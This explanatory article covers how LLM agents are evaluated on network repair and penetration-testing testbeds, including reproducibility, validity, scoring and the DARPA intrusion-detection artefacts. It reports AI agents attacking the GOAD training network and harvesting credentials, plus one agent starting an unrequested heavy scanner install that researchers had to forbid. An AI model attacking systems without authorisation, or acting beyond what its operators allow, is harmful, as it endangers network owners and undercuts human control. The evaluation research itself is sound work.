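# Evaluating LLM agents on realistic and live network testbeds: nondeterminism, reproducibility and validity

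## Agents, networks and tests: the basic ideas

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works towards a goal over many steps by issuing commands and reading the results. Companies now use agents to help run computer networks, and researchers test how well agents can repair, configure, attack or defend them. An evaluator can test an agent on a list of separate, well-defined problems or in a working network whose machines, users and services change while the agent acts. The working network is closer to the real job, but it makes controlled experiments much harder to run.

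### The agent and its harness

A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, keeps its notes and stops it at a limit. Suppose a branch office reports that it cannot reach head office. The harness gives the model this report and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a request that names a tool and its settings, for example to send a test message from one machine to another. The harness runs the test and returns the result, which is that no reply came. The model then requests the settings of a router along the way, and continues until it declares the job finished or runs out of turns. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the basic mechanism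 of a troubleshooting agent. More elaborate designs chain several model calls together on the same principle.

Any test of an agent is therefore a test of model and harness together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out. The harness can affect results considerably. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same 22 tools. One of them, SADE, also had written playbooks and helper scripts for finding faults. When the researchers gave both agents complaints about networks that had nothing wrong with them, SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs in which it answered, and the plain version in 11%. The playbooks seem to have given SADE more ways to find something to blame. The 24% figure therefore describes Claude Sonnet 4.6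 combined with SADE's harness and should not be read as the false-alarm rate of the model alone.

### A network has state

A network is a set of machines joined by links. Routers are the machines that pass traffic along. Each router keeps a routing table, which lists ranges of addresses and the neighbour that should receive traffic for each range. If no entry covers a branch office's addresses, the router discards traffic bound for that office, even if every cable and machine is working. This fault is called a broken route, and network engineers repair them routinely.

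The routing table is part of the network's state, which means everything about the network that an action can change and that affects what happens next. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, write the idea down as a rule, here slightly simplified:

sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state after t actions, aₜ is the agent's next action, and E is how the network responds to that action. In a repair task, the testers introduce a hidden fault into a healthy network. The agent gets only the complaint ("this link is down, help me fix it") and has to restore the network, using any sequence of actions that works.

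A wrong answer on an exam leaves the next question unchanged, but a wrong command can change the network that the agent has to work on in later steps. The agent may not notice the change, because it sees only the output of the commands it chose to run.

Human engineers provided a large-scale example of this in October 2021, when one command took down Facebook's services and disabled most of the means of restoring them. Tseng and colleagues put the outage at six hours. According to Facebook's own account, which a member of the network operators' mailing list NANOG quoted the next day, someone issued the command during routine maintenance to assess the spare capacity of the company's global backbone, and it took down every connection in the backbone. Engineers could not get into the data centres by the normal path or by the separate access network they kept for emergencies. Many of their internal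 repair tools had also stopped, because the tools relied on the company's name servers, the machines that turn names into addresses. The name servers still worked, but Communications of the ACM reported that they had withdrawn the routes that led to them, so nobody could reach them.

### One repair job in four forms

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can repair a broken route can set the job in at least four ways.

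The easiest test to run is a written question. The evaluator gives the agent the routing tables of a few routers, states which office cannot reach which, and asks for the commands that restore the connection. A program compares the reply with a reference answer. Every agent gets exactly the same question, and a wrong answer cannot damage a network. *Towards a Playground to Democratize Experimentation and Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2025) puts NetConfEval, a public set of network-configuration tests, in this class because the agent replies once, offline, and gets no feedback from a network. Such a test leaves out most of the job, since the agent never has to work out where to look or notice that its command failed.

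Marking is also unreliable, because several different sets of commands may restore the same route. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on whether the network ended up behaving as the task required, and separately on how closely their changes matched a reference configuration. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B completed 42% of tasks instead of 23%, but its match with the reference stayed at 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, so marking against the reference alone would have missed the improvement.

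In a simulation, the agent acts on a network that exists only as a calculation. The simulator holds a mathematical model of each router and link and works out what would happen to the traffic. The simulated messages arrive if the agent adds the right entry and go astray if it adds a wrong one, in which case the agent can look again and try something else. The evaluator has nearly complete control of the network and can stop simulated time or speed it up. *A Survey on Network Simulators, Emulators, and Testbeds*, by Gomez, Kfoury and colleagues, reports that a simulator gives the same result whatever computer it runs on. Random events can also be repeated exactly. The simulator ns-3 derives them all from a starting number called a seed, and *Random Variables*, a chapter of the ns-3 manual, explains that the seed is fixed by default, so the simulated network behaves identically in every run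 until the user changes the seed or the run number. The model driving the agent can still vary between runs. A simulation also contains only what its developers put into it, so it is unlikely to include a router that accepts a command and then does something its manual never mentioned, as a real one might.

Emulation runs real network software on virtual machines and links. Tseng and colleagues use an emulator called Kathará, in which each device is a container, an isolated compartment of one computer's operating system. The routers run FRRouting, a routing software package, and the Linux kernel forwards the messages. Only the hardware, cabling and layout are virtual. To set a repair task, the harness starts the network, runs the commands that create the fault, uses a probe to check that the fault is present, and then gives the agent a ticket. The ticket may be misleading. In one example,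 it gives a failed link as the cause when the actual cause is a missing route. Liu and colleagues come closer to practice by running commercial vendors' router images, so the agent has to use the vendor's own command language.

Experimenters lose some control at this point. One of the five actions that Liu and colleagues give their agents is to wait, because real routers exchange messages for a while after a change before they settle on new paths. An agent that tests its repair too early sees a failure that would have resolved on its own. Gomez and colleagues also warn that an emulated network can drift away from realistic behaviour when its host computer is short of resources.

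A live network is one that real people or services depend on while the test runs, so an outage at a branch office affects real users. The test includes real traffic and details a modeller might omit, such as a colleague changing something on a neighbouring router. But evaluators cannot responsibly introduce every fault they want to study, and they cannot return the network to an earlier state to test a second agent under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues rule out experiments on production networks because of safety, privacy and reproducibility concerns, and Liu and colleagues expect that few operators would let an agent configure one directly.

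Agents work on live networks, often as assistants to human staff. Wang and colleagues cite systems at Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba Cloud. They report that Alibaba Cloud's system, BiAn, located the faulty device with 95.5% accuracy across 357 incidents. Outsiders can do little to check such figures because the companies have released no data on the incidents.

### The vocabulary of a test

A testbed is a network of real or virtual machines used for testing, such as an emulated network on one workstation or a rack of physical routers. Gomez and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for shared facilities built on real hardware, which they rate as more realistic than emulators but hard to reproduce elsewhere. A cyber range is a testbed that imitates an organisation's network for attack or defence exercises. Armed forces and police use cyber ranges to train people, and an agent can take the trainee's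 place.

A task suite, or synthetic benchmark, is a fixed set of separate tasks, each with its own clean start and its own score. The term describes how the test is organised, so a suite can run on emulated networks. For example, Tseng and colleagues run each of their 200 scenarios on a freshly started emulated network. Because every task starts clean, a suite leaves out carry-over, where the side effects of one repair are still present during later tasks.

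A run is one complete attempt by an agent, from a fresh start until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. The scorer is the program or person that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic calls these a trial and a grader, and distinguishes what an agent reports from the state it leaves behind. For example, an agent may report that a route is back, but the scorer can check by sending a message to the branch office.

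Nondeterminism means that runs set up in the same way can produce different outcomes. Tseng and colleagues ran each of three agents three times on all 200 scenarios. In 8% of the 600 agent-scenario pairs, the score differed between two runs by at least half of its full range. Both the model and the network can cause such differences.

Because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, evaluators report success as a probability. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, pass@k that at least one of k runs does, and pass^k that all k do. The gap between pass@k and pass^k can grow quickly with k. If an agent repairs a route in 75% of runs, and the runs are independent, then pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass^3 is the more relevant figure for someone who plans to let the agent work on the network unsupervised.

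### Repeating an experiment

In *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines categories of results by who can obtain them again and with whose equipment.

A result is repeatable when the same team can get it again with the same setup. Tseng and colleagues made this kind of check by running three passes on their own workstation, and they report averages because individual scores varied between passes.

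A result is reproducible when a different team can get it with the first team's setup. Tseng and colleagues have released their scenarios, harness and logs, so another laboratory could start the same emulated networks and check whether SADE still reports nonexistent faults in about a quarter of its answers. One full pass takes about 59 hours and costs about $165 in model fees, which most university groups could afford.

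A result is replicable if a different team can get it using a setup they built themselves. In *Reproducible Network Experiments Using Container-Based Emulation*, Handigol and colleagues (2012) used their own emulator, Mininet-HiFi, to try to replicate the key findings of published network experiments, including one on how large a router's buffers should be.

ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducible" and "replicable" in 2020 to match other sciences, so older papers may use the two words the other way round (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). None of the three terms requires identical numbers. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) requires results to agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and the differences must not change the main claims. For an agent, a second team should therefore look for a similar success rate, not the same commands in the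 same order.

### What a result is a result about

A score can repeat perfectly and still mislead.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Tseng and colleagues point out that if every network in a test contains a fault, an agent that checks the ticket and an agent that simply believes it reach the same diagnosis, so the score doesn't show whether an agent can check.

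External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their emulated networks cannot faithfully reproduce faults that appear only at high speed or on special hardware, so a good score on these networks does not measure how well an agent handles those faults.

The obvious remedy for weak external validity is a more realistic network, but realism makes results harder to reproduce. Gomez and colleagues observe that minor disturbances can change the outcome of a real-world test. For a route repair, these include a burst of traffic, a routing message that arrives a second late, or a colleague's half-finished change on the next router. Such disturbances are also much of what makes the repair resemble real work, so removing them stabilizes the results but makes the test more like a written question. If they remain, the same agent may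 repair the route one day and fail the next, and nobody, especially at another laboratory, can recreate the earlier network conditions to find out why.

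## Choosing between a realistic network and a set of separate tasks

Security researchers have argued since at least 2000 about how far a test network can differ from a real one before the results stop being useful. The argument now extends to agents that do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's network with permission and reporting its weaknesses. As in route repair, each action can change the network for later steps. Testing agents on a whole network keeps that difficulty, while using separate tasks removes most of it.

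### The case for a whole network

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) ran an attacking agent against a whole network, Game of Active Directory (GOAD), and explained why they had not used a benchmark of separate problems. GOAD is a public network for training penetration testers.

One of their examples is password guessing. Company networks often lock an account after a few wrong guesses, and a guess that is one character off counts as wrong. Testers can turn off lock-outs to keep a test running, but the agent can then guess without limit, and the test rewards repeated guessing that would fail in a real company.

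Attacks also fail at random. EternalBlue, a well-known exploit for a flaw in Windows, often fails even against a vulnerable machine. Sometimes it crashes the machine, and the agent can't take any later step that depended on that machine. Separate tasks are usually designed so that the right move always works. They also tend to have no users. On a company network, people open shared folders and log in to servers all day, and some attacks work by waiting for them to do so.

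Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, note that separate tasks also leave out chains of dependent steps. An attacker may have to take over an ordinary account before a more sensitive operation becomes possible. Benchmark designers often split such chains into single steps so that they can score each one, which means the agent never has to plan. Network repair also involves dependent steps. In the 2021 Facebook outage, engineers had to regain access to the data centres before they could repair anything.

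A pilot test supports the point about chains. Happe and Cito (2026) report in *Cochise* that mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness for programming tasks, achieved an initial break-in on GOAD but did not progress to a larger compromise. It might well have earned a good score on a set of single-step tasks. Happe and Cito caution that they tried only one combination of harness and model.

Some of these omissions are avoidable. A designer can leave lock-outs switched on in a separate task, simulate a user who logs in every few minutes, or include several dependent steps in a task. But a clean start always removes carry-over, such as an account that the agent locked an hour earlier while trying something else.

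Happe and Cito credit the general argument to Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's 2010 paper on machine learning for intrusion detection, *Outside the Closed World*. In Happe and Cito's summary, synthetic environments can give researchers too simple a picture of how attackers behave. They extend the argument from programs that watch traffic to agents that act. It probably applies more strongly to agents, because an unrealistic reply from the network also changes what the agent does next.

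### How artificial traffic misled researchers

By 2010, people who worked on intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic and raise an alarm at signs of an attack, had good reason to distrust synthetic tests. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Real traffic contains private email and passwords, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic for an imaginary air force base and inserted attacks into it. Eight organisations submitted 18 systems to the 1999 round. The best four detected 40% to 55% of the attacks within their scope when limited to ten false alarms a day.

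In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (November 2000), which concentrated on the 1998 round, McHugh objected that nobody had shown the artificial traffic to be a fair substitute for real traffic. The laboratory said that its traffic resembled that of real bases, but it published very little on how it had measured the resemblance and offered no evidence that a detector would raise as many false alarms on artificial traffic as on real traffic. On four days that McHugh checked, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits per second. The imaginary base also had a flat network with so little internal structure that the laboratory could not run one type of flooding attack directly.

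McHugh did not claim to know that any of this had changed the results. He argued that experimenters may use a contrived environment only if they show that the contrivance did not affect the outcome, for example with a pilot study, and he could find no sign of one. He also granted that this was the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison he knew of.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the artificial traffic could distort the results. They wrote a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It looked at a single byte of each message that opens a connection, recorded the values that occurred during a week without attacks, and afterwards raised an alarm at any new value. The best version, which looked at the third of the four numbers in the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false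 alarms. That would have made it competitive with the top systems of 1999. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the artificial traffic with an equal duration of real traffic from a university server, the same detector caught no attacks.

The addresses explain most of this. In the two attack-free weeks, only 29 different outside machines opened connections to the imaginary base. The university server had 24,924 such visitors, and more than half of them appeared only in the second half of the recording. In the artificial traffic, an unfamiliar address was therefore a strong sign of an attack, even at a public web server, where most visitors ought to be unfamiliar. One smaller clue was the hop counter, a number that routers reduce as they pass a message on. In many attack messages it was one lower than in normal traffic, which Mahoney and Chan attribute to the laboratory generating the attacks and the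 normal traffic on different machines.

Features like these, which come from how the data were made rather than from what they represent, are artefacts. Serious detectors relied on them too. LERAD, one of Mahoney and Chan's own detectors, caught 87 attacks in the artificial traffic, and 49 of those detections had a sensible explanation by their somewhat subjective criteria. With real traffic mixed in, it caught only 30, but 25 of those had a sensible explanation. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, still described the data as widely used despite the known artefacts.

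The Lincoln data were a serious attempt at realism, with a whole network, a mix of services based on traffic from a real base, and emails that followed the statistics of English. This episode is therefore not clearly a point in favour of realism. The imitation had regularities that real traffic lacks, and the first users of the data had no way of knowing about them. A cyber range can have the same problem. For example, the only machine with any traffic may be the one that matters, or every planted fault may be on the router whose settings changed last. An agent can then do well by exploiting the pattern.

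Mahoney and Chan's trick is just as useful for agents. Before trusting a testbed, an evaluator can run a deliberately simple script on it, such as one that tries a single standard attack and stops, or one that restarts every router in turn. If the script scores nearly as well as the agent, the agent's score is weak evidence of its ability.

### The case for separate tasks

Happe and Cito have themselves used separate tasks. In 2023 they tested whether a model could gain administrator rights on lin.security, a practice machine with several weaknesses. They report that models always took the same simple routes, so a success revealed nothing about the other weaknesses. For their next study, they and a colleague built 12 test cases, with a separate machine for each class of weakness. An agent that succeeds on one of those machines has shown a particular skill, and a failure has a limited number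 of possible causes.

Separate tasks are also much cheaper to repeat. Each of the 2025 runs on GOAD lasted two hours, and six runs cost $138.93 in model fees. Tseng and colleagues' full pass through 200 network-repair scenarios costs about $165. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models at different prices, but the difference in the number of scored attempts is very large. GOAD also needs at least 32 GB of memory and about 190 GB of disk space.

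The strongest objection to GOAD is that it has no authoritative list of its weaknesses, and its maintainers keep adding more. The designer of a separate task usually knows what the weakness is and what counts as finding it. GOAD's partial documentation shows dozens of possible routes through the network, many of which an attacker has to combine. Happe and Cito can count the accounts and machines that an agent took over, but they cannot estimate what share of the weaknesses it found. A client who pays for a penetration test cares a good deal about that share, since a real intruder may use a weakness that the test missed.

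Writing a list after the fact doesn't fully solve this. PenHeal's developers tested their agent on another practice machine, metasploitable2, and listed the classes of attack it contained. Happe and Cito point out that other guides to the machine include more classes, which invalidates any percentage based on the developers' list.

Dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, measured coverage of 14 categories of attack technique on GOAD itself. Models without a specialised harness covered between 21% and 54%, and dos Santos says they tend to fall back on familiar attacks, much as the older models did on lin.security. With the harness, coverage rose to between 96% and 100%. But dos Santos also developed the harness, which includes 22 specialised agents for the kinds of attack that GOAD is known to allow. A score near 100% therefore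 mostly shows that the harness works through its own checklist, and it is unknown how much of GOAD lies outside that checklist.

The choice of tasks can also make a set misrepresent a job. Many of the security suites come from hacking competitions, which include cryptography and forensics puzzles of a kind that penetration testers rarely work on. Happe and Cito note that only 19 of the 200 tasks in one such collection, the NYU CTF dataset, are website tests that a penetration tester would carry out. An agent could therefore do well on the whole collection and still be poor at penetration testing.

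### Six runs on a training network

The 2025 study on GOAD shows the benefits and drawbacks of evaluating agents on a whole network. GOAD resembles the network of a badly maintained small company. It uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions, and has five Windows servers and 30 user accounts across three domains. A domain is a group of accounts and machines under common administration, so an intruder who becomes its administrator controls everything in it. GOAD also simulates staff by producing network activity at regular intervals. Attacks that intercept other people's logins depend on this activity.

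The agent started on one Linux machine inside the network with a list of likely user names and no passwords, as if an intruder had already got past the outer defences. Its harness, also called Cochise, divided the work between two OpenAI models. o1 kept a written plan and chose each job, and GPT-4o wrote the commands for it over up to ten rounds, starting each job with no memory of the previous one. Happe and Cito made the runs on 28 and 29 January 2025, when these were leading models, though both are now long out of date.

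Each run ended after two hours, and the researchers stopped after six runs because the last two had turned up nothing new. They counted an account as compromised only if the agent obtained its password or successfully used a stolen login credential. Professional penetration testers reviewed the logs and also counted open leads, which were promising weaknesses the agent had written down but not yet followed up.

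| Run | Accounts compromised | Open leads | Planning rounds | Invalid commands | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 38.3% | $18.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 45.7% | $9.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 37.8% | $25.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 61 | 31.9% | $35.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 38 | 27.5% | $16.89 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 66 | 34.7% | $32.93 |

Every run compromised at least one account, which was a notable result in early 2025. The 11 successes involved only five different accounts. The agent may have kept taking the easy routes, or few other accounts may have been within reach in two hours. Spending more did not obviously help, since the most expensive run compromised one account and the cheapest compromised two.

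Even the cost per success depends on what one counts. Happe and Cito report an average of $17.47 per compromised account, which is the mean of the six runs' costs per account. Dividing the total cost by the 11 successes gives $12.63, and dividing it by the five different accounts gives $27.79. The last figure is probably the most useful to a client, who gains little from repeated reports of the same weak account.

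About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid. Some called programs that did not exist on the machine, and others had missing or malformed settings. The agent failed in 94% of its attempts to use one password-cracking program because it supplied the data in a form the program could not use. The low account counts in runs 4 to 6 could therefore reflect poor strategy, trouble with syntax or bad luck, and the counts alone do not show which. A few separate tasks on that program would at least have shown whether syntax was a problem.

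The logs record agent behaviour that a task designer might not have thought of. The agent found a script in a shared folder and recognised a login and password in it. Conventional security scanners do not extract information from loose text files in this way for use in later attacks. In a preliminary test, the agent began to install a large vulnerability scanner whose database can take six hours to update, and Happe and Cito had to forbid it.

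GOAD also has artefacts. Its simulated staff typically act every five minutes, unlike real employees, and the researchers let each command run for up to ten minutes partly so that the agent would observe this activity. The user names come from *Game of Thrones*, and the agent suggested passwords on the same theme. A more serious worry is that GOAD is public, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. Happe and Cito searched the logs for shortcuts, such as the agent using a password it hadn't discovered, and found none. Anyone using GOAD with a newer model would need to repeat the search, because that model will have more recent training data.

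### The same network in 2026

By May 2026, newer models were doing far better. Happe and Cito rewrote Cochise as a 630-line harness and ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on GOAD, five times each. In every run, the model took control of at least one domain, and each model took all three in three of its five runs. Gemini compromised about 16 accounts an hour at 11 cents each and Opus about 38 an hour at 74 cents each, whereas the older models had managed fewer than one an hour.

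The improvement is real, but the number of accounts exaggerates it. An agent that becomes administrator of a domain can copy the credentials of all its users at once, which takes the count from a few accounts to dozens. A fortyfold increase in accounts per hour therefore doesn't show that the agents became forty times as capable. The harness had also changed, so the gain may not come from the models alone. Counting domains makes more sense, but with three domains a run can have only four possible results.

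The two models also tie on that scale, although Opus cost about 12 times as much per hour. Happe and Cito conclude that targets as easy as GOAD leave little room to measure further progress. Later in 2026, dos Santos reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took over all three domains in 134 minutes with a specialised harness, starting from a valid user account. Harder tasks can be added to a suite one at a time, but when a whole network becomes too easy, someone has to harden it or build another. Happe and Cito suggest networks with fewer weaknesses, several stages, and active defenders.

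### What other evaluators have chosen

Most researchers have not tested attacking agents on whole networks. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers on such agents, published between July 2023 and February 2025, which used 18 testbeds. Only two testbeds gave the agent a whole network as its target. One was GOAD, which Happe and Cito used in their own study, and the other came from Singer and colleagues' study of multi-stage attacks. The agent attacked a single machine over a network in 14 of the other testbeds and was already on the machine in the remaining two. None of the 18 had defenders who changed settings or tried to block the agent, so even the two whole networks lacked part of the realism that Happe and Cito ask for.

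The evaluators also made few runs. Fourteen of the 18 evaluations gave a number, and it ranged from one to ten for each model, with a median of five. (The text of the survey puts the maximum at six, but its table lists ten runs for a system called RapidPen, and the stated mean of 4.6 is correct only if those ten are included.)

The same number of runs produces more scored attempts on a set of separate tasks than on a realistic network. The median testbed in the survey had 15 tasks, so five runs produce 75 scored attempts, while five runs on GOAD produce only five. The 75 attempts are not fully independent, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, but they at least show which tasks are hard for the agent.

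### Matching the test to the question

The choice should depend on what the evaluator wants to find out. Separate tasks are better for questions about a particular skill, such as whether an agent can read a routing table or use a certain program correctly. They are also better for comparing two agents, or two versions of a harness, because detecting a small difference takes many attempts, and few evaluators have the resources to run that many on a whole network.

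A whole network is the right choice for testing whether an agent can finish a job, including when its own earlier mistakes get in the way. An agent that passes separate tests on finding a broken route, correcting it and checking the result may still fail to repair a branch office's connection, for example because its first correction cut off its own access to the router. Evaluators also need something close to a real network to see behaviour that nobody thought to write a task about, and for that purpose they should plan to spend more time on the logs than on the scores.

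An evaluator can't use GOAD or a borrowed company network to measure what share of the faults or weaknesses an agent finds. That requires building the network, planting the faults and keeping a list of them. The list will probably still be incomplete, so a person should check any reported finding that is not on it before marking it as a false alarm.

Evaluators who can run both kinds of test can start with a few long runs on the network, read the logs, and write separate tasks for the points where the agent got stuck. After the Cochise runs of January 2025, malformed commands would have been the obvious problem to write tasks for first. Once the agent passes those tasks, a second set of runs on the network will show whether it gets further.

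## Writing the tasks and scoring the outcomes

A task needs a starting network, an instruction for the agent and a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. The rule is usually the hardest part to write, because most faults have more than one correct repair. If a router has lost its route to a branch office, an engineer can type the route back in, restart the program that should have learned it from a neighbouring router, or send the traffic another way. A scorer that checks whether messages now reach the office would accept all three repairs, including the two that a check for one particular command would reject.

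Scoring the final state of the network is therefore fairer than scoring the commands, but the evaluator must then specify which other conditions must hold at the end. An agent could reconnect a branch office by deleting a firewall rule that blocks outsiders, and a scorer that only sends a test message would count that as a success.

### A formal model of a repair

Zhou and colleagues designed NetArena so that a program can generate tasks and score them without an expert writing out every answer. Their full rule for how the network's state s responds to an action a also includes the action's parameters, θ. For example, the action "assign an address" has a port and an address as its parameters. The rule is:

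sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ(θₜ))

To create a repair task, the program applies a hidden series of harmful actions, F, to a healthy network s₀:

s_faulty = E(s₀, F)

The agent does not have to undo F step by step. The routing tasks use five kinds of fault, such as a disabled port or a wrong entry in the routing table, and the harder tasks combine two of them. The program can vary the layout and the details of each fault, so it can produce as many tasks as the evaluator wants.

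The repaired network must be equivalent to s₀ only in the respect that matters for the task, so some settings can differ. In the routing tasks, every machine must be able to reach every other, and the scorer checks this by making each machine send a test message to all the rest.

NetArena measures correctness, safety and latency. Correctness is 1 if the final state is equivalent to the healthy one, and 0 otherwise. Safety is 1 only if every state along the way satisfies the task's constraints, such as leaving working services alone. Latency is the time or number of steps the agent needs.

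Safety needs its own score, as a small example shows. Suppose one router connects offices in Leeds, York and Hull, and the router's port for Leeds has lost its address. York and Hull can still reach each other, and the constraint is that they must stay connected.

| Step | Agent's action | Leeds connected? | York and Hull connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | No | Yes |
| 1 | Reads the router's settings | No | Yes |
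| 2 | Replaces the address of York's port with the one meant for Leeds | No | No |
| 3 | Gives York's port its old address back | No | Yes |
| 4 | Gives Leeds's port the right address | Yes | Yes |

The run scores 1 for correctness because all three offices are connected at the end, but 0 for safety because the state after step 2 broke the constraint. Its latency is four steps. A scorer that checked only the final state would give this run full marks, even though on a live network the York office would have been offline until the agent corrected its mistake. Zhou and colleagues report a real failure of this type, in which a model assigned incorrect addresses and broke working connections.

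For the routing tasks, the appendix to *NetArena* describes a different safety rule from the one in the formula. It deducts marks for any configuration command that fails to resolve the problem, even a harmless one. Under that rule, an agent that correctly repairs the first of two faults could lose marks because the second is still there. Anyone comparing safety rates needs to know which rule the scorer applied.

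### What the first results showed

Zhou and colleagues tested five agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024 that newer ones have long since overtaken. The tasks covered data-centre planning, routing repair, and the rules that control which cloud services may talk to each other. Average correctness was 24%, and even the best agent stayed below 60%. (A comparison table in the same paper gives 44% and does not explain the difference.)

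The agents based on GPT-4o often issued unsafe fixes, while others frequently left faults alone even when a safe fix existed. An agent that changes nothing can get a perfect safety score, so a safety score means little without a correctness score.

Testing on more tasks made it easier to tell the agents apart. With 100 to 150 tasks per application, the agents' confidence intervals (the ranges likely to contain their true success rates) overlapped by as much as 85%, but the overlap fell to 0 with thousands of generated tasks. In the cloud-service application, two agents looked about equally safe after 150 tasks, but 2,000 tasks showed that one was noticeably less safe.

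These narrow intervals apply only to the kind of task the program generates. Every routing task has a single router, with faults drawn from the same five kinds, so another thousand tasks would not show how an agent handles a conflict between two routers.

### Newer tests of configuration and repair

Liu and colleagues criticise NetArena for this simplicity, and their own test, NetConfArena, uses several routers. They wrote 96 task templates and made five versions of each, varying the addresses and other details. Four models attempted all 480 tasks both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 3,840 runs of up to 20 turns each.

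The scorer splits each instruction into parts and has a hidden test for each part. Each test runs a diagnostic command and checks the output against a fixed rule, for example that the best path to a certain network must go through a certain neighbour. An agent passes a task only if it passes all the tests.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, passing 85.2% of the tasks with extended reasoning off. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, passed 4.6% in the same mode. Current agents can evidently do much of this work. These results are only loosely comparable with NetArena's 24% because the tasks, tools and scoring all differ.

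DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best agent, correctly declared the job finished in 73.1% of its runs. In about another 12%, the network was correct when the agent reached the 20-turn limit, but it had not declared the job done. Scoring by state counts these runs as successes. An operator might not, since an agent that keeps working after the network is correct could break something.

A check of the final state also misses faults that an agent causes and then repairs, as happened in one published log. The agent had to set three routing preferences across four routers. Its rule for the third preference replaced its rule for the first, because both applied to the same port, and also cut one router off from a network it was supposed to reach. The agent noticed a few turns later, undid the change and then passed every test. NetArena's step-by-step check would probably have marked the run as unsafe.

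*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) added a test of whether a configuration still works after being applied twice. Automation tools often reapply settings to a running network, and a series of commands that works on an unconfigured router can interrupt service on a working one. The scorer therefore runs the agent's configuration commands again on the finished network and rechecks the requirements.

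Four models each attempted five tasks, with up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per run. GPT-5 succeeded in 24% of its runs and the other three models in 5% to 12%. GPT-5's success rate was 60% on the basic task but only 13% on the intermediate tasks and 17% on the expert ones. The paper describes 25 repetitions of each task per model, but its reported total of 75 runs per model implies 15, which is consistent with the percentages.

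Twabi and colleagues also prove that the same commands always produce the same score, but the proof assumes that the network responds to each command in exactly one way. They report no experiment that replays commands to check whether a real network does this. The proof therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that all variation between runs came from the models.

Much larger networks appear in Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used 231 broken networks with up to 754 devices and up to eight simultaneous faults. The agent edits copies of the configuration files, and a program then calculates how traffic would flow and compares the result with a list of requirements. The two main scores are:

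Fix score = fixed / (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)

Regression rate = newly broken / (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)

Suppose a fault violates ten requirements, and the agent restores eight of them but breaks ten others. Its fix score is 8/20, or 40%, and its regression rate is 10/20, or 50%. If the denominator left out the newly broken requirements, the fix score would be 80%.

When GPT-5 mini had to answer in a single reply, its fix score was 33.9% and its regression rate was 13.3%. When it worked as an agent with up to 30 steps, its fix score rose to 45.2% and its regression rate fell to 4.4%, while the cost per network rose from about 2 cents to 9 cents. Asadli and colleagues then let the agent call the checking program while it worked. The regression rate fell further, to 1.3%, but the fix score also fell, to 40.8%, perhaps because the warnings made the model more cautious. The checking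 program gave the agent the same breakdown that the scorer used at the end. Few operators have such a complete list of requirements, so an agent working for them would get less help.

### Partial credit

A fix score of 45.2% is an average of partial successes, not the share of networks the agent repaired, and such averages can hide many failures. In NetConfArena, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning passed an average of 66% of the tests per task but completed only 23% of the tasks. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with an average test score of 96.1%, completed only 85.2%. Partial credit is useful for finding which parts of a task an agent fails and for comparing agents that rarely complete one. It is a poor main measure because an office with nine of its ten settings right may still have no connection.

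An evaluator can award partial credit by having an expert solve the task and record the steps, then giving the agent a mark for each step it repeats. These lists of "golden steps" are no longer valid when the agent's tools change. Asadli and colleagues tested one version of their agent that fetched configuration files on demand and another that received all the available material at the start. With GPT-5 mini, the fix score was 40.8% for the first version and 49.1% for the second. A golden step such as "open the faulty router's file" would have given the second version no credit, because it already had the file.

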